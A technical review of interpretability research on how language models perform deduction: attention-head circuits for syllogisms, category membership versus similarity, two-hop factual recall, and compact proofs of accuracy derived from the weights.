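> score = (Δ_patched − Δ_original) / (Δ_altered − Δ_original)

where Δ is the logit of the altered prompt's answer minus the logit of the original prompt's answer. A score of 0.25 means that patching the head moves Δ a quarter of the way to its value on the altered prompt.

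In Gemma 2 9B, they identified 13 heads and sorted them into four families:

| Family | Heads | Position where they act | Where they attend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rule-locating | 19.11, 21.7, 22.5, 23.12 | the question letter, B | the B in "A implies B" and the full stop after it |
| rule-moving | 20.7, 23.6, 24.15 | the colon before the answer | the question letter and the two tokens after it |
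| fact-processing | 24.5, 25.7, 26.0, 26.12 | the colon | mainly the fact that the proof should cite |
| decision | 28.12, 30.9 | the colon | the right first letter, in both the rules and the facts |

The first family brings information about the rule to the question letter, and the second carries it to the colon, where the model predicts its first letter. The third adds information about the facts. The decision heads then attend to A, which becomes the answer.

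Mistral has similar families of heads. Its clearest rule-locating head, 12.9, puts an average of 93.0% of its attention on the conclusion of the right rule. The rule-moving head 13.11 puts 54.2% on the question letter, compared with 5.2% on the next highest position. The fact-processing heads 16.12 and 16.14 attend mostly to the facts and tend to give false ones less attention. Head 19.8 has the cleanest pattern of the decision heads. These percentages are shares of the attention each head gives to the current problem, excluding the worked examples.

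A head can also have different roles at different positions. Mistral's head 14.26 belongs to the rule-locating family at the question letter and to the fact-processing family at the colon.

### Changing the question, the rules and the facts

Attention patterns don't prove that the model uses what a head reads, so Hong and colleagues changed different parts of the prompt and patched each head's query, key and value vectors separately. A head compares the query vector at its own position with the key vector at each position it could read, then copies value vectors from the positions that match.

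Changing the question letter affects all four families of heads, because each later step depends on the question. But in Gemma 2 9B, patching value vectors alone had a large effect only for the rule-moving heads. These heads attend to the same place whatever the question is, so a new question changes only the content they carry.

Swapping the order of the two rules doesn't change the correct answer. But if we patch a rule-locating head's keys from the swapped prompt into the original run, the key that matches B is at the other rule's position, so the head attends to the wrong rule. In Gemma 2 9B, the strongest effects came from patching the keys of heads 17.9, 19.11, 22.5 and 23.12. The last three are rule-locating heads in the table, but 17.9 isn't in the reported circuit.

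Flipping the truth values of K and M changes the first letter of the answer to a question about P from K to M. In Mistral, the only keys in the facts section with a high score (about 0.34) belonged to the group that includes heads 16.12 and 16.14. The decision heads' keys had little effect, but their query vectors at the colon had a larger one (about 0.28 for head 19.8). The fact-processing heads therefore seem to read the truth values and write something at the colon that changes where the decision heads attend. This is good causal evidence for the order of the last two steps, but it comes only from "or" questions. For the linear chain, the first letter doesn't depend on the truth value of A, so the same test would have to use a later word, the final "True" or "undetermined".

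Patching can't always separate the effects of neighbouring heads. Heads share keys in groups of two in Gemma 2 9B and groups of four in Mistral, so changing a key affects the whole group. Sharing can also hide a head's contribution, because the rest of its group may preserve the old answer when the experimenter patches only that head. Hong and colleagues added Mistral's heads 9.25 and 9.26 to the circuit after patching whole groups and inspecting attention patterns.

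### Freezing the other heads

To test sufficiency, Hong and colleagues ran the model on the altered prompts but froze the heads outside the circuit at their activations from the original prompts. They then divided the resulting preference for the new answer by the intact model's preference for it. A result of 1 means that the circuit alone switches the answer fully, and −1 means that the model still prefers the old answer just as strongly:

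| Heads that can respond to the new question | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| all four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| all except rule-locating | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| all except rule-moving | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| all except fact-processing | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| all except decision | −1.11 | −0.89 |

Each family of heads is necessary for most of the effect. Freezing the fact-processing heads reduces the effect the least in both models, perhaps because the first letter of a linear proof doesn't depend on the facts.

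The test covers only part of the inference. The two prompts have the same rules and facts, and later tokens can't affect earlier ones in these models, so everything the model computes before the question letter is identical in both runs. The circuit is sufficient to switch from one question to another after the model has processed the rules and facts, with all its MLP layers running normally. Hong and colleagues deliberately limit their circuit to heads that respond to the question, and they call verifying the sufficiency of reasoning circuits a major open problem.

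They also examined the step after the model writes "A is true", when it has to cite the rule. Mistral and Gemma 2 9B reuse their rule-locating and decision heads there, at other positions, which suggests that the heads have a role beyond the first letter.

### Differences between the three models

Mistral and Gemma come from different companies and had different training, so the resemblance between their circuits is evidence that ordinary pretraining tends to produce such heads. But the circuits aren't identical. In Gemma 2 9B, the rule-locating heads often repeat their attention pattern at the two tokens after the question letter, and the rule-moving heads read from all three positions.

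Gemma 2 27B does more in parallel than the 9B model. Some of its fact-processing heads affect the output directly, whereas those in the 9B model mostly act through the decision heads. The 27B model also has two heads, 23.13 and 23.31, that attend to the word "and" or "or" in the relevant rule. Changing only that word showed that these heads influence the answer.

These extra heads may be due as much to the test as to the model. Hong and colleagues gave the 27B model a fuller version of the task that included both "and" and "or", so it had to distinguish the two. They also had less computing power for this model and studied it less thoroughly.

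### Small transformers trained on the same task

Hong and colleagues also trained small transformers without MLP layers on two million longer problems, in which the linear chain has two rules, such as "A implies D" and "D implies B". The smallest network that reliably reached 100% accuracy had three layers with three heads each. An answer counted as correct only if every token was right.

This network divides the work differently. In the second layer, the attention output at the question letter contains a "routing vector" whose sign depends on which chain the question is about. For a linear question, the third layer's heads put over 90% of their attention on the question letter. A simple classifier can already read A from the network's activations there with more than 97% accuracy, so the third layer only has to pass the answer on. For other questions, these heads put less than 5% of their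 attention on the question letter and attend to the rules and facts instead.

Interventions by Hong and colleagues showed that the routing vector selects what the third layer does but doesn't contain the answer. When they subtracted the vector's average from the activations on linear questions, the network consistently gave the right first letter for the other chain. When they added the vector on questions about the other chain, the third layer's attention moved to the question letter, but the network didn't give the right letter for the linear chain in over 90% of cases.

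The network computes the answer for the other chain in stages. The second layer's activations at the answer position indicate a letter that the facts make true if the operator is "or", and a false one if it is "and". Two heads in the third layer identify the letters that start the correct chain, and the network's output combines this information with the second layer's. Replacing the second layer's activations at that position with those from a problem with the opposite operator lowered accuracy from 100% to 70.9%.

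The network could reach perfect accuracy without following the linear chain link by link from B through D to A. Each problem contains only one such chain, so the network could recognise the type of question and find the chain's first letter by elimination. Adding a second linear chain would test whether it does this.

Most of the visible work in the large models happens after the question arrives, in fairly separate stages. Hong and colleagues had expected them to resemble the small models. We can't tell from this comparison why they differ, because the small networks also had only three layers, solved longer problems and were trained on nothing else. Still, the small networks show that a model can be right every time without its parts having clearly separate roles. Mistral has all four families of heads and still gets 30% of the "or" questions wrong, so having such roles doesn't guarantee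 right answers.

### What the heads leave open

The name "rule-locating" may be too strong. In the example above, the question letter B occurs only once before the question, as the conclusion of its rule, so a head that attends to the previous mention of the same letter would find the right rule every time. Some of Gemma's rule-locating heads also attend to the word "implies", which suggests they may do something more specific. A better test would include the rules "A implies B" and "B implies D" and ask about B. A head that looks up the rule for B should attend to the B in "A implies B" and not the B in "B implies D". The difference matters because a model that confused the two positions would treat "A implies B" as "B implies A".

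It is also unclear which component connects B to A within the rule. The rule-locating heads attend to B and the full stop, not to A. Earlier heads may copy A to the full stop, and the rule-locating heads could then copy it from there. Alternatively, the rule-locating heads may copy only the rule's position, which the decision heads could use to find A. Both possibilities fit the attention patterns and patching scores.

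One could test whether the rule-locating heads carry the letter or the position by taking their output from a prompt with "M implies B" in the same place and inserting it into the original run. The logit of M should rise at the expense of A if the heads carry the letter, but the model should still answer A if they carry the position. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis mostly concerns attention patterns. Methods that work on the weights could test whether head 12.9 matches all 26 letters, and by what margin.

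### Choosing premises in written reasoning

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, looked for similar heads in models that write out several steps. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and two Qwen 3 models, on problems with many facts and rules between letters. After some worked examples, the models write steps in this format:

> KB = {A, D}
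>
> F(KB['A'], Rule2) => 'B'

KB is the list of facts established so far. The second line derives B from the fact A and rule 2, "if A then B", so it has the same structure as our syllogism.

Nguyen and colleagues first checked which tokens of the correct steps had a probability below 0.8. Most of these tokens belonged to three decisions: which fact to use, whether to add another fact, and which rule to apply. The conclusion B was usually easy to predict, since a model that has already written "Rule2" only has to copy the letter after "then". Nguyen and colleagues then searched for the heads responsible for the three decisions. Like the circuit for the first letter in Mistral and Gemma, these heads select the premises rather than draw the conclusion.

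The search used four kinds of corrupted prompt:

| What changes in the prompt | Decision it affects |
| --- | --- |
| a fact | which fact to use |
| the conditions of two rules | whether to add another fact |
| the condition of a rule the model would use | which rule to apply |
| the order of search in the worked examples | which fact to use |

They used activation patching on each head and measured how much the probability of the original choice rose. Patching at the changed words identifies "reading" heads, and patching just before the choice identifies "decision" heads.

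The third corruption breaks the middle term, for example by changing "if A then B" to "if Q then B". But the published example also changes the fact written just before the rule number. A high score at that point could therefore come from a head that matches the fact to the rule's condition, or from one that just carries the written fact forward.

In all four models, the reading heads were mostly in earlier layers than the decision heads. Among the decision heads, those that match rule conditions came first, followed by those for the search order, then those for choosing a fact and a rule, then those for deciding whether to add another fact. In Llama, patching a single head raised the probability of the right rule by over 30 percentage points. Many heads had several roles. Llama's heads 10.1, 10.2 and 11.12 all helped to read facts, rules and rule conditions, so its circuits overlap more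 than the four families in Gemma 2 9B.

Nguyen and colleagues then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads, about 3% of the total, to zero. The share of correct steps fell almost to zero in every model, a much larger drop than after removing random heads. Phi-4's accuracy fell to 44.6% on ProntoQA and 29.2% on ProofWriter, another logic benchmark. These scores are close to guessing, since ProntoQA has two possible answers and ProofWriter has three. The model still wrote in the right format.

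The heads are necessary for this kind of written reasoning, but they aren't specific to it. Removing all of them also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, substantially more than removing the same number of random heads. Random heads are a weak control because many of them may do little on any task. Removing heads that matter equally for some unrelated task would better show whether the damage to deduction is special. Hong and colleagues tested whether the heads they selected in Mistral and Gemma are sufficient when the others can't respond, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't run this test on theirs.

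## Category membership or resemblance in pretrained models

Hong et al. and Nguyen et al. put both premises in the prompt. If the prompt supplies only the rule, such as "all birds have drens", a model asked about sparrows has to get the membership premise, "sparrows are birds", from its weights.

Given the rule that all birds have drens, a pretrained model could conclude that sparrows have drens by looking up the stored category of sparrows and matching it to "birds" in the rule. This is a Barbara syllogism, since sparrows are a class. Or the model could extend the property to anything that resembles birds closely enough, without using category membership. Both methods give the right answer here because sparrows are typical birds.

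Psychologists have had the same debate about people. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) cites a 1998 study by Steven Sloman in which participants extended new properties from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds.

### Penguins and bees

To tell the hypotheses apart, we need atypical members and similar non-members. On one of the scales that Rodriguez and colleagues use, similarity to "bird" is 0.95 for eagles, 0.92 for bees, 0.82 for penguins and 0.08 for cabinets. A model that relies on membership should extend a property of birds to eagles and penguins but not to bees or cabinets. A model that relies on resemblance should favour bees over penguins, so any cut-off low enough to include penguins also includes bees.

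Rodriguez and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models from 2023 and 2024: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. With our letters, the question was "Given that A are daxable, is it true that C are daxable?" ("Daxable" is an invented word.)

The test covers 44 categories, from "food" to "garden tool", with 2,016 pairs of a category and a member. Each category also has as many non-members as members. Half are the most similar non-members and half are the least similar. One similarity measure comes from word meanings in text, and the other comes from people's judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out.

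Here are four of the questions with Gemma 2 9B's answers, using the measure based on human judgements. The last column is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no":

| C (category: garden tool) | Member? | Similarity | Membership predicts | Resemblance predicts | Model's "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| shovel | yes | 0.83 | yes | highest | 0.99 |
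| hose | yes | 0.72 | yes | third | 0.76 |
| spear | no | 0.81 | no | second | 0.55 |
| ham | no | 0.13 | no | lowest | 0.01 |

Neither hypothesis fits all four answers. Resemblance can't explain why the model gives "yes" a higher probability for the hose than for the spear, since the hose is less similar to garden tools. Category membership can't explain why "yes" is less probable for the hose than for the shovel, or why it is more probable than "no" for the spear.

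Either hypothesis could be adjusted to fit better. The model may not clearly classify hoses as garden tools, in which case a pure membership lookup would also give an uncertain answer. Or the model may use another kind of resemblance, by which hoses are closer to garden tools than spears are. Asking the model directly whether hoses are garden tools would help test the first possibility.

### Results for all the pairs

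The models answered 79% to 85% of the questions correctly with the measure based on human judgements, and 84% to 90% with the text-based measure, which selects different non-members. They also usually answered "no" when the two properties didn't match, for example when they were told that birds are daxable and asked whether robins have feps.

A model could score 75% on these questions without using category membership. If it answered "no" only for the least similar non-members, it would be right about all the members and half of the non-members. Three of the four models scored 79% or 80% with the measure based on human judgements, which is only 4 or 5 points higher.

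The correlations between similarity and "yes" answers, 0.59 to 0.68 on this measure, should also be compared with a baseline above zero. If members and the similar non-members are about equally similar to the category, a model that used only membership would still show a correlation of about 0.4, because the least similar items are all non-members. The observed correlations are higher, so resemblance probably does affect the answers.

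The average answers within each group are clearer evidence. Whether or not C was a member, the models favoured "yes" more when C was similar to the category. But they generally leaned towards "yes" for members, even dissimilar ones, and towards "no" for non-members, even similar ones. Llama 3, however, leaned towards "yes" for similar non-members when similarity was measured using human judgements. So membership and resemblance both help to predict the answers.

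### Searching for a membership variable

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked inside the models for a variable that represents whether C is a kind of A. They used distributed alignment search, which learns which directions in an activation vector behave like a proposed variable. Together, these directions form a subspace. Let h be an activation in one prompt and h′ the activation at the same place in another. The experimenter replaces only the part of h that lies in the subspace:

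> h_new = h + P(h′ − h)

Here P projects a vector onto the subspace. Suppose the question in the first prompt is whether an orchid is a bird, and in the second whether a robin is a bird. If the subspace encodes category membership, the replacement should change the first prompt's answer from "no" to "yes". The intervention's accuracy is the share of cases in which the answer matches the second prompt's membership value.

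The method worked best around the last token of C's name, at about layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. Replacing activations at the category's name had little effect. This makes sense because C comes later in the prompt, so the model can't compare the two until it processes C.

The crucial test uses only conflicting pairs, which are members with low similarity and non-members with high similarity. These are the results in percent for the measure based on human judgements, at the best position and layer:

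| Model | Correct answers without intervention | Intervention, all pairs | Intervention, conflicting pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 79 | 80 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 83 | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 80 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85 | 85 | 67 |

The drop is smaller with the text-based measure, from 86–90% to 81–85%. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and resemblance are entangled in the models' representations.

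We can check whether the drop supports this by working out what would happen if the subspace held only membership. Inserting the hose's membership into the prompt about spears would then combine "is a garden tool" with the spear's high similarity. A shovel has the same combination, so the model should confidently answer "yes". Inserting membership alone would therefore make many conflicting pairs easier.

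Conflicting pairs are 34% of the test set. If Gemma 2 9B gets 95% of the other pairs right without intervention, it must get about 66% of the conflicting pairs right to reach 85% overall. A subspace with only membership should then score about 80% on them. That is the average of 95%, for cases where the two prompts differ in membership, and 66%, for cases where they don't. A subspace that carries the model's whole judgement, including resemblance, should score only about 66%. The observed 67% is much closer to this. (The 95% is a guess, but any value from 90% to 100% puts the prediction for pure membership at least ten points above the result.)

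The learned subspace probably doesn't hold accurate membership alone, but membership and resemblance may still be separable. If the model wrongly stores hoses as something other than garden tools, a subspace that held only membership would still carry that mistake. Or another layer might hold membership before the model combines it with resemblance.

A second experiment trained the search only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, where both hypotheses predict the same answers. On conflicting pairs, the accuracy of the resulting interventions fell substantially in every model. The search therefore tends to find resemblance when its training data don't distinguish it from category membership.

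*Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, a 2026 benchmark, sets a stricter condition for such interventions by requiring a swap to change the answer about the subject's category but leave its other attributes alone. For example, if we changed a penguin's category from bird to fish, the model should apply rules about fish to penguins but still describe them as black and white. If the colour changed too, the swap would have altered more than category membership.

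### Reversing the question

Category membership is asymmetric, since all robins are birds but not all birds are robins. The similarity scores miss this because the score between robins and birds is the same in either order. A model that relies on such a score should therefore treat "birds are daxable, so robins are daxable" and "robins are daxable, so birds are daxable" the same way.

When Rodriguez and colleagues swapped the terms in pairs where the first belongs to the second, the models changed from "yes" to "no" in only 24% to 49% of cases. Deduction would require "no" every time, but the models may have treated the reversed question as a request for a plausible guess, and people also generalise from robins to birds. Changing the prompt also raised Gemma 2 2B's figure from 24% to 55%.

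The interventions provide stronger evidence of direction in Gemma 2 9B. Rodriguez and colleagues took cases in which inserting the subspace had changed "no" to "yes", then reversed the terms in both prompts. The intervention at the last token of the conclusion's noun then produced "yes" in only 7% or 8% of cases, depending on the similarity measure. A subspace that held only a symmetrical similarity score should have worked in both directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the intervention still worked in 71% to 77% of reversed cases.

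### "Birds" and "all birds"

The prompts used "birds are daxable" rather than "all birds are daxable". Linguists call such statements generics. Generics allow exceptions, so "dogs are friendly" can be true even though some dogs aren't. A model that is less confident about penguins than about eagles may therefore be interpreting the sentence sensibly instead of failing to apply a universal rule.

*Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) shows that this wording matters. The study started with ten models that process both images and text, and kept the two that reliably recognised categories and understood "all" and "some", which were the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. These models extended a new property to a particular bear most readily when told it was true of "all bears", less so for "bears", and least for "some bears". Children from the age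 of four show the same order.

In the middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, "every bear" was close to "all bears", and "certain bears" was close to "some bears", so the grouping followed meaning rather than wording. Padmanabhan and colleagues didn't test whether the model's answers depend on these representations. Repeating the comparison of hoses and spears with "all garden tools" would also be useful, since typicality shouldn't matter when a rule has no exceptions.

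### How training ties categories to resemblance

Part of the difficulty may come from how models learn categories. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities and arranged them in a tree of categories. They then continued the ordinary training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models, with sentences stating the entities' properties making up about 2% to 4% of the text. Entities in the same category shared properties, but the text never stated which category an entity belonged to.

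When the training text gave one entity a new property, the models extended it more to the entity's closest relative than to entities elsewhere in the tree. Huang and colleagues traced the same tendency to a single output-value matrix, but here it appeared in full pretrained models. The difference between the closest relative and other entities disappeared without the shared properties. Sobotka and colleagues also recovered the whole tree from OLMo 2 1B by grouping entities with similar activations.

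In these models, the same shared properties determine both category membership and similarity of activations. The tree has no equivalent of a penguin or a bee, so training on this data would not reward a model for separating membership from resemblance. Real text contains statements like "penguins are birds", which could teach a model membership independently of resemblance.

The learned categories also affected properties that appeared only in the prompt. After a model had learned the tree, a few sentences giving one entity a new property made the model favour that property for that entity's relative. But sentences that grouped the entities differently could override the stored categories. Categories had a weaker effect during training in larger models given the same data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise each fact quickly and have less need for shared structure.

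### From Dallas to Austin

Questions about places show a clearer intermediate step. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". Dallas is C, Texas is A, and Austin takes the place of B, with both premises stored in the weights.

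To trace the steps, they trained a replacement model that approximates Haiku's MLP layers with 30 million features. Each feature responds to few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning. An attribution graph shows which features raise which others on a particular prompt. Here, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that favour the names of capitals. The Texas and capital features together raised the probability of "Austin".

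The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. They suppressed the Texas features and activated features from prompts about other places, such as a prompt about the state containing Oakland. The rest of the prompt still mentioned Dallas:

| Features activated in place of Texas | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
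| none (original model) | – | Austin | 98% |
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

A memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce these answers, so Haiku must have some way of getting from the inserted place to its capital. Places other than US states needed much stronger activation, so they seem to fit this circuit less well.

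### The direct path

The graph also links the Dallas features directly to features that favour "Austin", bypassing Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses genuine two-step reasoning alongside this shortcut.

The swaps don't show how much each path normally contributes. To suppress Texas, Lindsey and colleagues set its features to −2 times their usual value instead of zero. Suppose the Texas path adds 1 to Austin's score and the direct path adds 1.5. Setting the Texas path to zero leaves a score of 1.5, which may be enough for the right answer. Multiplying it by −2 gives −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, so the model no longer answers Austin, even though the direct path normally contributes more. Removing each path separately, without reversing its sign, would give a better comparison.

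*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) applied an automated method to 100 questions about capitals similar to the Dallas one, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The method found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 of them, so Dallas isn't an isolated case. People found such features that it had missed in two of the other three. But finding the features doesn't show that the answer depends on them, and capitals are among the best-known facts about places. Lindsey and colleagues say their own graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

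Other research suggests that the balance between the paths varies. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, concludes that models often bypass the intermediate step. It cites a study that traced failures of knowledge editing to neurons linking the first entity directly to the last. Such links, like those Lin and colleagues described, don't change when someone edits only one premise. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) finds that direct recall matters more in weaker models and on harder questions. It also argues that strict step-by-step circuits can't easily explain chains of more than two steps.

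When the direct path is missing, a model can still fail to connect the two steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes some failures on unfamiliar second steps to a mismatch between layers, similar to the one Lin and colleagues tried to fix with their identity bridge.

### Why this is not yet a universal rule

A model can name the capital of the state that contains Dallas by looking up that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. These two lookups come in the same order as in our syllogism, but the second retrieves a fact about Texas rather than a rule about all Texan cities.

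We could rephrase the second fact as the rule "All cities in Texas have Austin as their state capital." It would then follow that Dallas does too. We can't tell from the swaps whether Haiku represents anything like this rule, because the single fact about Texas gives the same answers.

The difference matters for facts that don't apply to every part of a state. Texas has a coast, but Dallas is far inland. A circuit that passed every property of Texas on to Dallas would produce the false conclusion that Dallas has a coast, although it would still get the capital right. A better test of the syllogism would state in the prompt that either "all cities in Texas" or "the state of Texas" has an invented property, then ask the model whether Dallas has it. If the model uses the Texas features to make the inference, replacing them with California's should remove the conclusion in the first case. In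 the second case, the model shouldn't reach that conclusion even before the replacement.

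## Reading a circuit from trained weights and proving what it does

Lindsey and colleagues swapped the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and learned what those features do on the prompts they tested. An argument from the weights could cover every prompt, but it would have to describe what the weights compute and bound the effect of everything the description leaves out.

### Reading one row of weights

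In *Deductron*, Rychlik (2018) built a small network whose weights can be read as logic. It decodes the letters X and O from an image of their upper halves, ∨ and ∧, which can run together into a long wave. The middle of a wave looks the same for both letters, so the network has to store how the wave began.

Rychlik first wrote an ordinary program for this and then turned its logical conditions into weights. The image is three pixels tall, and the program looks at two neighbouring columns at a time, an old one and a new one. An X begins at the top, so the program detects it with this condition:

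> new top AND NOT old middle AND NOT old top

A threshold unit computes this with a weight of 1 for the new top pixel, −1 for each of the other two, and a bias of −0.5. Rychlik also trained the same design from examples. With a method that makes random changes to the weights, the network could learn to decode from a single image of six letters, and in some runs the learned decoder was logically equivalent to the one he had built by hand.

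Trained weights are rarely as tidy as 1 and −1. Suppose training produced this row instead, with a bias of −2.0:

| | Top | Middle | Bottom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old column | −5.1 | −2.5 | 0.3 |
| New column | 4.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

If only the old middle and new top pixels are lit, the sum is −0.3 and the unit correctly stays off. If the old bottom and new middle pixels are also lit, the sum is 0.4 and the unit wrongly fires, so the row doesn't compute the condition for all 64 combinations of six pixels. But a correctly written column never has more than one lit pixel, and the row computes the condition for all 16 combinations that meet this restriction.

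If the weight of −2.5 were −3.5, the row would be right in all 64 cases, because the lowest sum in any case where the unit should fire would be 2.0 and the highest sum in any other case would be −0.6. We can also prove properties of larger networks by comparing worst cases, without running every input.

### A transformer that tries every possibility

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) reverse engineered a two-layer transformer that solves a logic problem called 2-SAT. The input is a list of clauses, each joining two statements or their negations with "or". The network must decide whether the list is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true or false to the statements (a valuation) makes every clause true.

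The syllogism about an individual can take this form. Let A stand for "Lassie is a dog" and B for "Lassie has lungs". Then B follows from the premises if these three clauses can't all be true:

> A
>
> (not A) or B
>
> not B

We can write a single statement as a clause by repeating it, as in "A or A". If A is false, the first clause fails. If A is true and B is false, the second fails, and if both are true, the third fails. No valuation satisfies every clause, so the conclusion follows.

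Palumbo and colleagues used lists of ten clauses with up to five variables, so each list has at most 2⁵ = 32 valuations. After training on 1.2 million lists, the network classified 99.76% of new lists correctly.

The first layer parses the clauses. At the second statement of each clause, the layer's attention head reads mainly from that statement and the one before it, so this position holds the whole clause. The second layer's heads read from these positions and move the information to the last token, where the MLP computes the answer.

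We can read part of the decision directly from the weights. Multiplying the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding matrix gives a coefficient for how much each of the 512 hidden units raises the logit of "satisfiable". Only 35 units have coefficients large enough to matter, and one of those units is hardly ever active. The other 34 all have coefficients above 2.9, so the final step is close to an OR gate, with a high activation in any one of them making the network answer "satisfiable".

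Palumbo and colleagues had to look at activations to find out what the 34 units respond to. A unit tends to be active when particular valuations satisfy the list, so together the units seem to cover the possible valuations. Some units respond to several valuations, and sometimes a satisfying valuation makes a unit less active. Palumbo and colleagues therefore described the units in two ways. The simpler description lists the valuations that switch each unit on, while the more complex one uses decision trees, which can also include valuations that switch it off.

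### Four requirements for an explanation

They treat an explanation as a program with the same sequence of steps as the network. To compare the two, one needs a translation from activations into symbols, such as from a vector to the clause "(not A) or B", and another from symbols back into activations. The explanation then has to meet four axioms:

| Axiom | Test |
| --- | --- |
| prefix equivalence | Run the program from the start up to some step. Its result should match the network's activations at that point. |
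| component equivalence | Give one step of the program the network's own activations from just before that step. The result should match the activations just after it. |
| prefix replaceability | Replace everything the network does up to some step with the program. The final answer should stay the same. |
| component replaceability | Replace a single step of the network. The final answer should stay the same. |

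Each test may fail on a small share ε of inputs. The prefix tests are necessary because errors can accumulate. If each of three steps is wrong 5% of the time, the whole chain could be wrong 15% of the time.

These are the failure rates in percent, given as the upper limits of 95% confidence intervals. The prefix and component tests gave the same results for both of these steps:

| Step of the explanation | Internal values that differ | Final answers that change |
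| --- | --- | --- |
| parsing the clauses | 0.004 | 4.2 |
| trying valuations (simple lists) | 30.9 | 0.3 |
| trying valuations (decision trees) | 18.2 | 1.3 |

The 0.004 means that the parser made no mistakes on 80,000 test problems. The other two rows show that the simple lists describe the hidden units less accurately but preserve more of the answers, so someone who checked only the answers would have chosen the less accurate description.

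The low rates of changed answers also depend on boosting the activations. When Palumbo and colleagues replaced the hidden units, they gave every active unit an activation of 2, although they counted a unit as active once it reached 0.5. Without the boost, 13.5% of answers changed with the simple lists and 24.9% with the decision trees. The size of the activations evidently matters, and neither description includes it.

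The parser's near-perfect score does not depend on the order of the statements within a clause. If "A or B" and "B or A" count as different, up to 84.9% of the parsed lists are wrong. Order doesn't matter for "or", but a parser that turned "all A have B" into an unordered pair would lose the distinction between the rule and its converse. The 2-SAT format avoids this problem because the word "not" marks the condition.

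The choice of translation can affect the result too. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a well-known explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The explanation matched perfectly at the middle step when they grouped the internal values one way, but never matched when they rounded those values to one decimal place instead.

Guo and colleagues' three-layer network would be a good subject for these tests. Their explanation implies that the query's second buffer holds the category, so the test would be to write a standard vector for "torvel" into that buffer and check that the network still answers "drens". Ordinary activation patching is a less demanding test because it inserts whatever the network produced on another prompt, including information that the explanation doesn't mention.

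The axioms still only give error rates for randomly drawn inputs, so they don't guarantee that the network's output is correct for any particular untested input.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers over all possible inputs. Each transformer takes four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest, using one layer with one attention head and no MLP layer. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random starting weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

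In these networks' weights, the attention score rises by an average of 1.24 for each increase of one in the number being read, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The head then copies the number it reads, because the output-value matrix raises that number's logit by about 21.7 more than it raises the other logits on average.

For the input 60, 59, 12, 3, these averages give 60 about 77% of the attention and 59 about 23%. The logit of 60 exceeds the logit of 59 by (0.77 − 0.23) × 21.7, or about 12. For the input 60, 59, 59, 59, the single 60 gets 53% and the three 59s share 47%, so the difference falls to about 1.5. Real weights vary around their averages, and in close cases like this one a small deviation could change the answer.

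A proof consists of a program that computes a number b from the weights and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Because running the program accounts for most of a proof's length, Gross and colleagues measure that length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and needs no explanation of the weights.

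A shorter proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average of what it reads. An input with four different numbers therefore behaves like a mixture of simpler inputs, each containing only the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number. If the network gives the correct answer on all the simpler inputs, it also does so on the mixture, so the program has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four.

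The shortest proofs check only pairs. They use the discovery that the attention score depends almost entirely on the number being read rather than the number at the reading position. The program uses the worst possible value for anything it no longer computes exactly.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| combinations of three | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
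| pairs | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| pairs, with separate worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| pairs, with a simplified query-key matrix | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The true accuracy is the same in every row. Checking combinations of three takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the guarantee drops by less than five percentage points. Checking pairs saves much less computation and lowers the guarantee far more.

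The difference between 70.2% and 34.9% comes from how the program combines worst cases. Suppose f and g both depend on a number y. When y is 1, f is 0 and g is 10, and when y is 2, f is 10 and g is 0. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives 0. Moving the average of g for each y into f before taking the minimums gives the correct 10. This works well only if g depends mainly on y, and we learn whether it does by understanding the weights.

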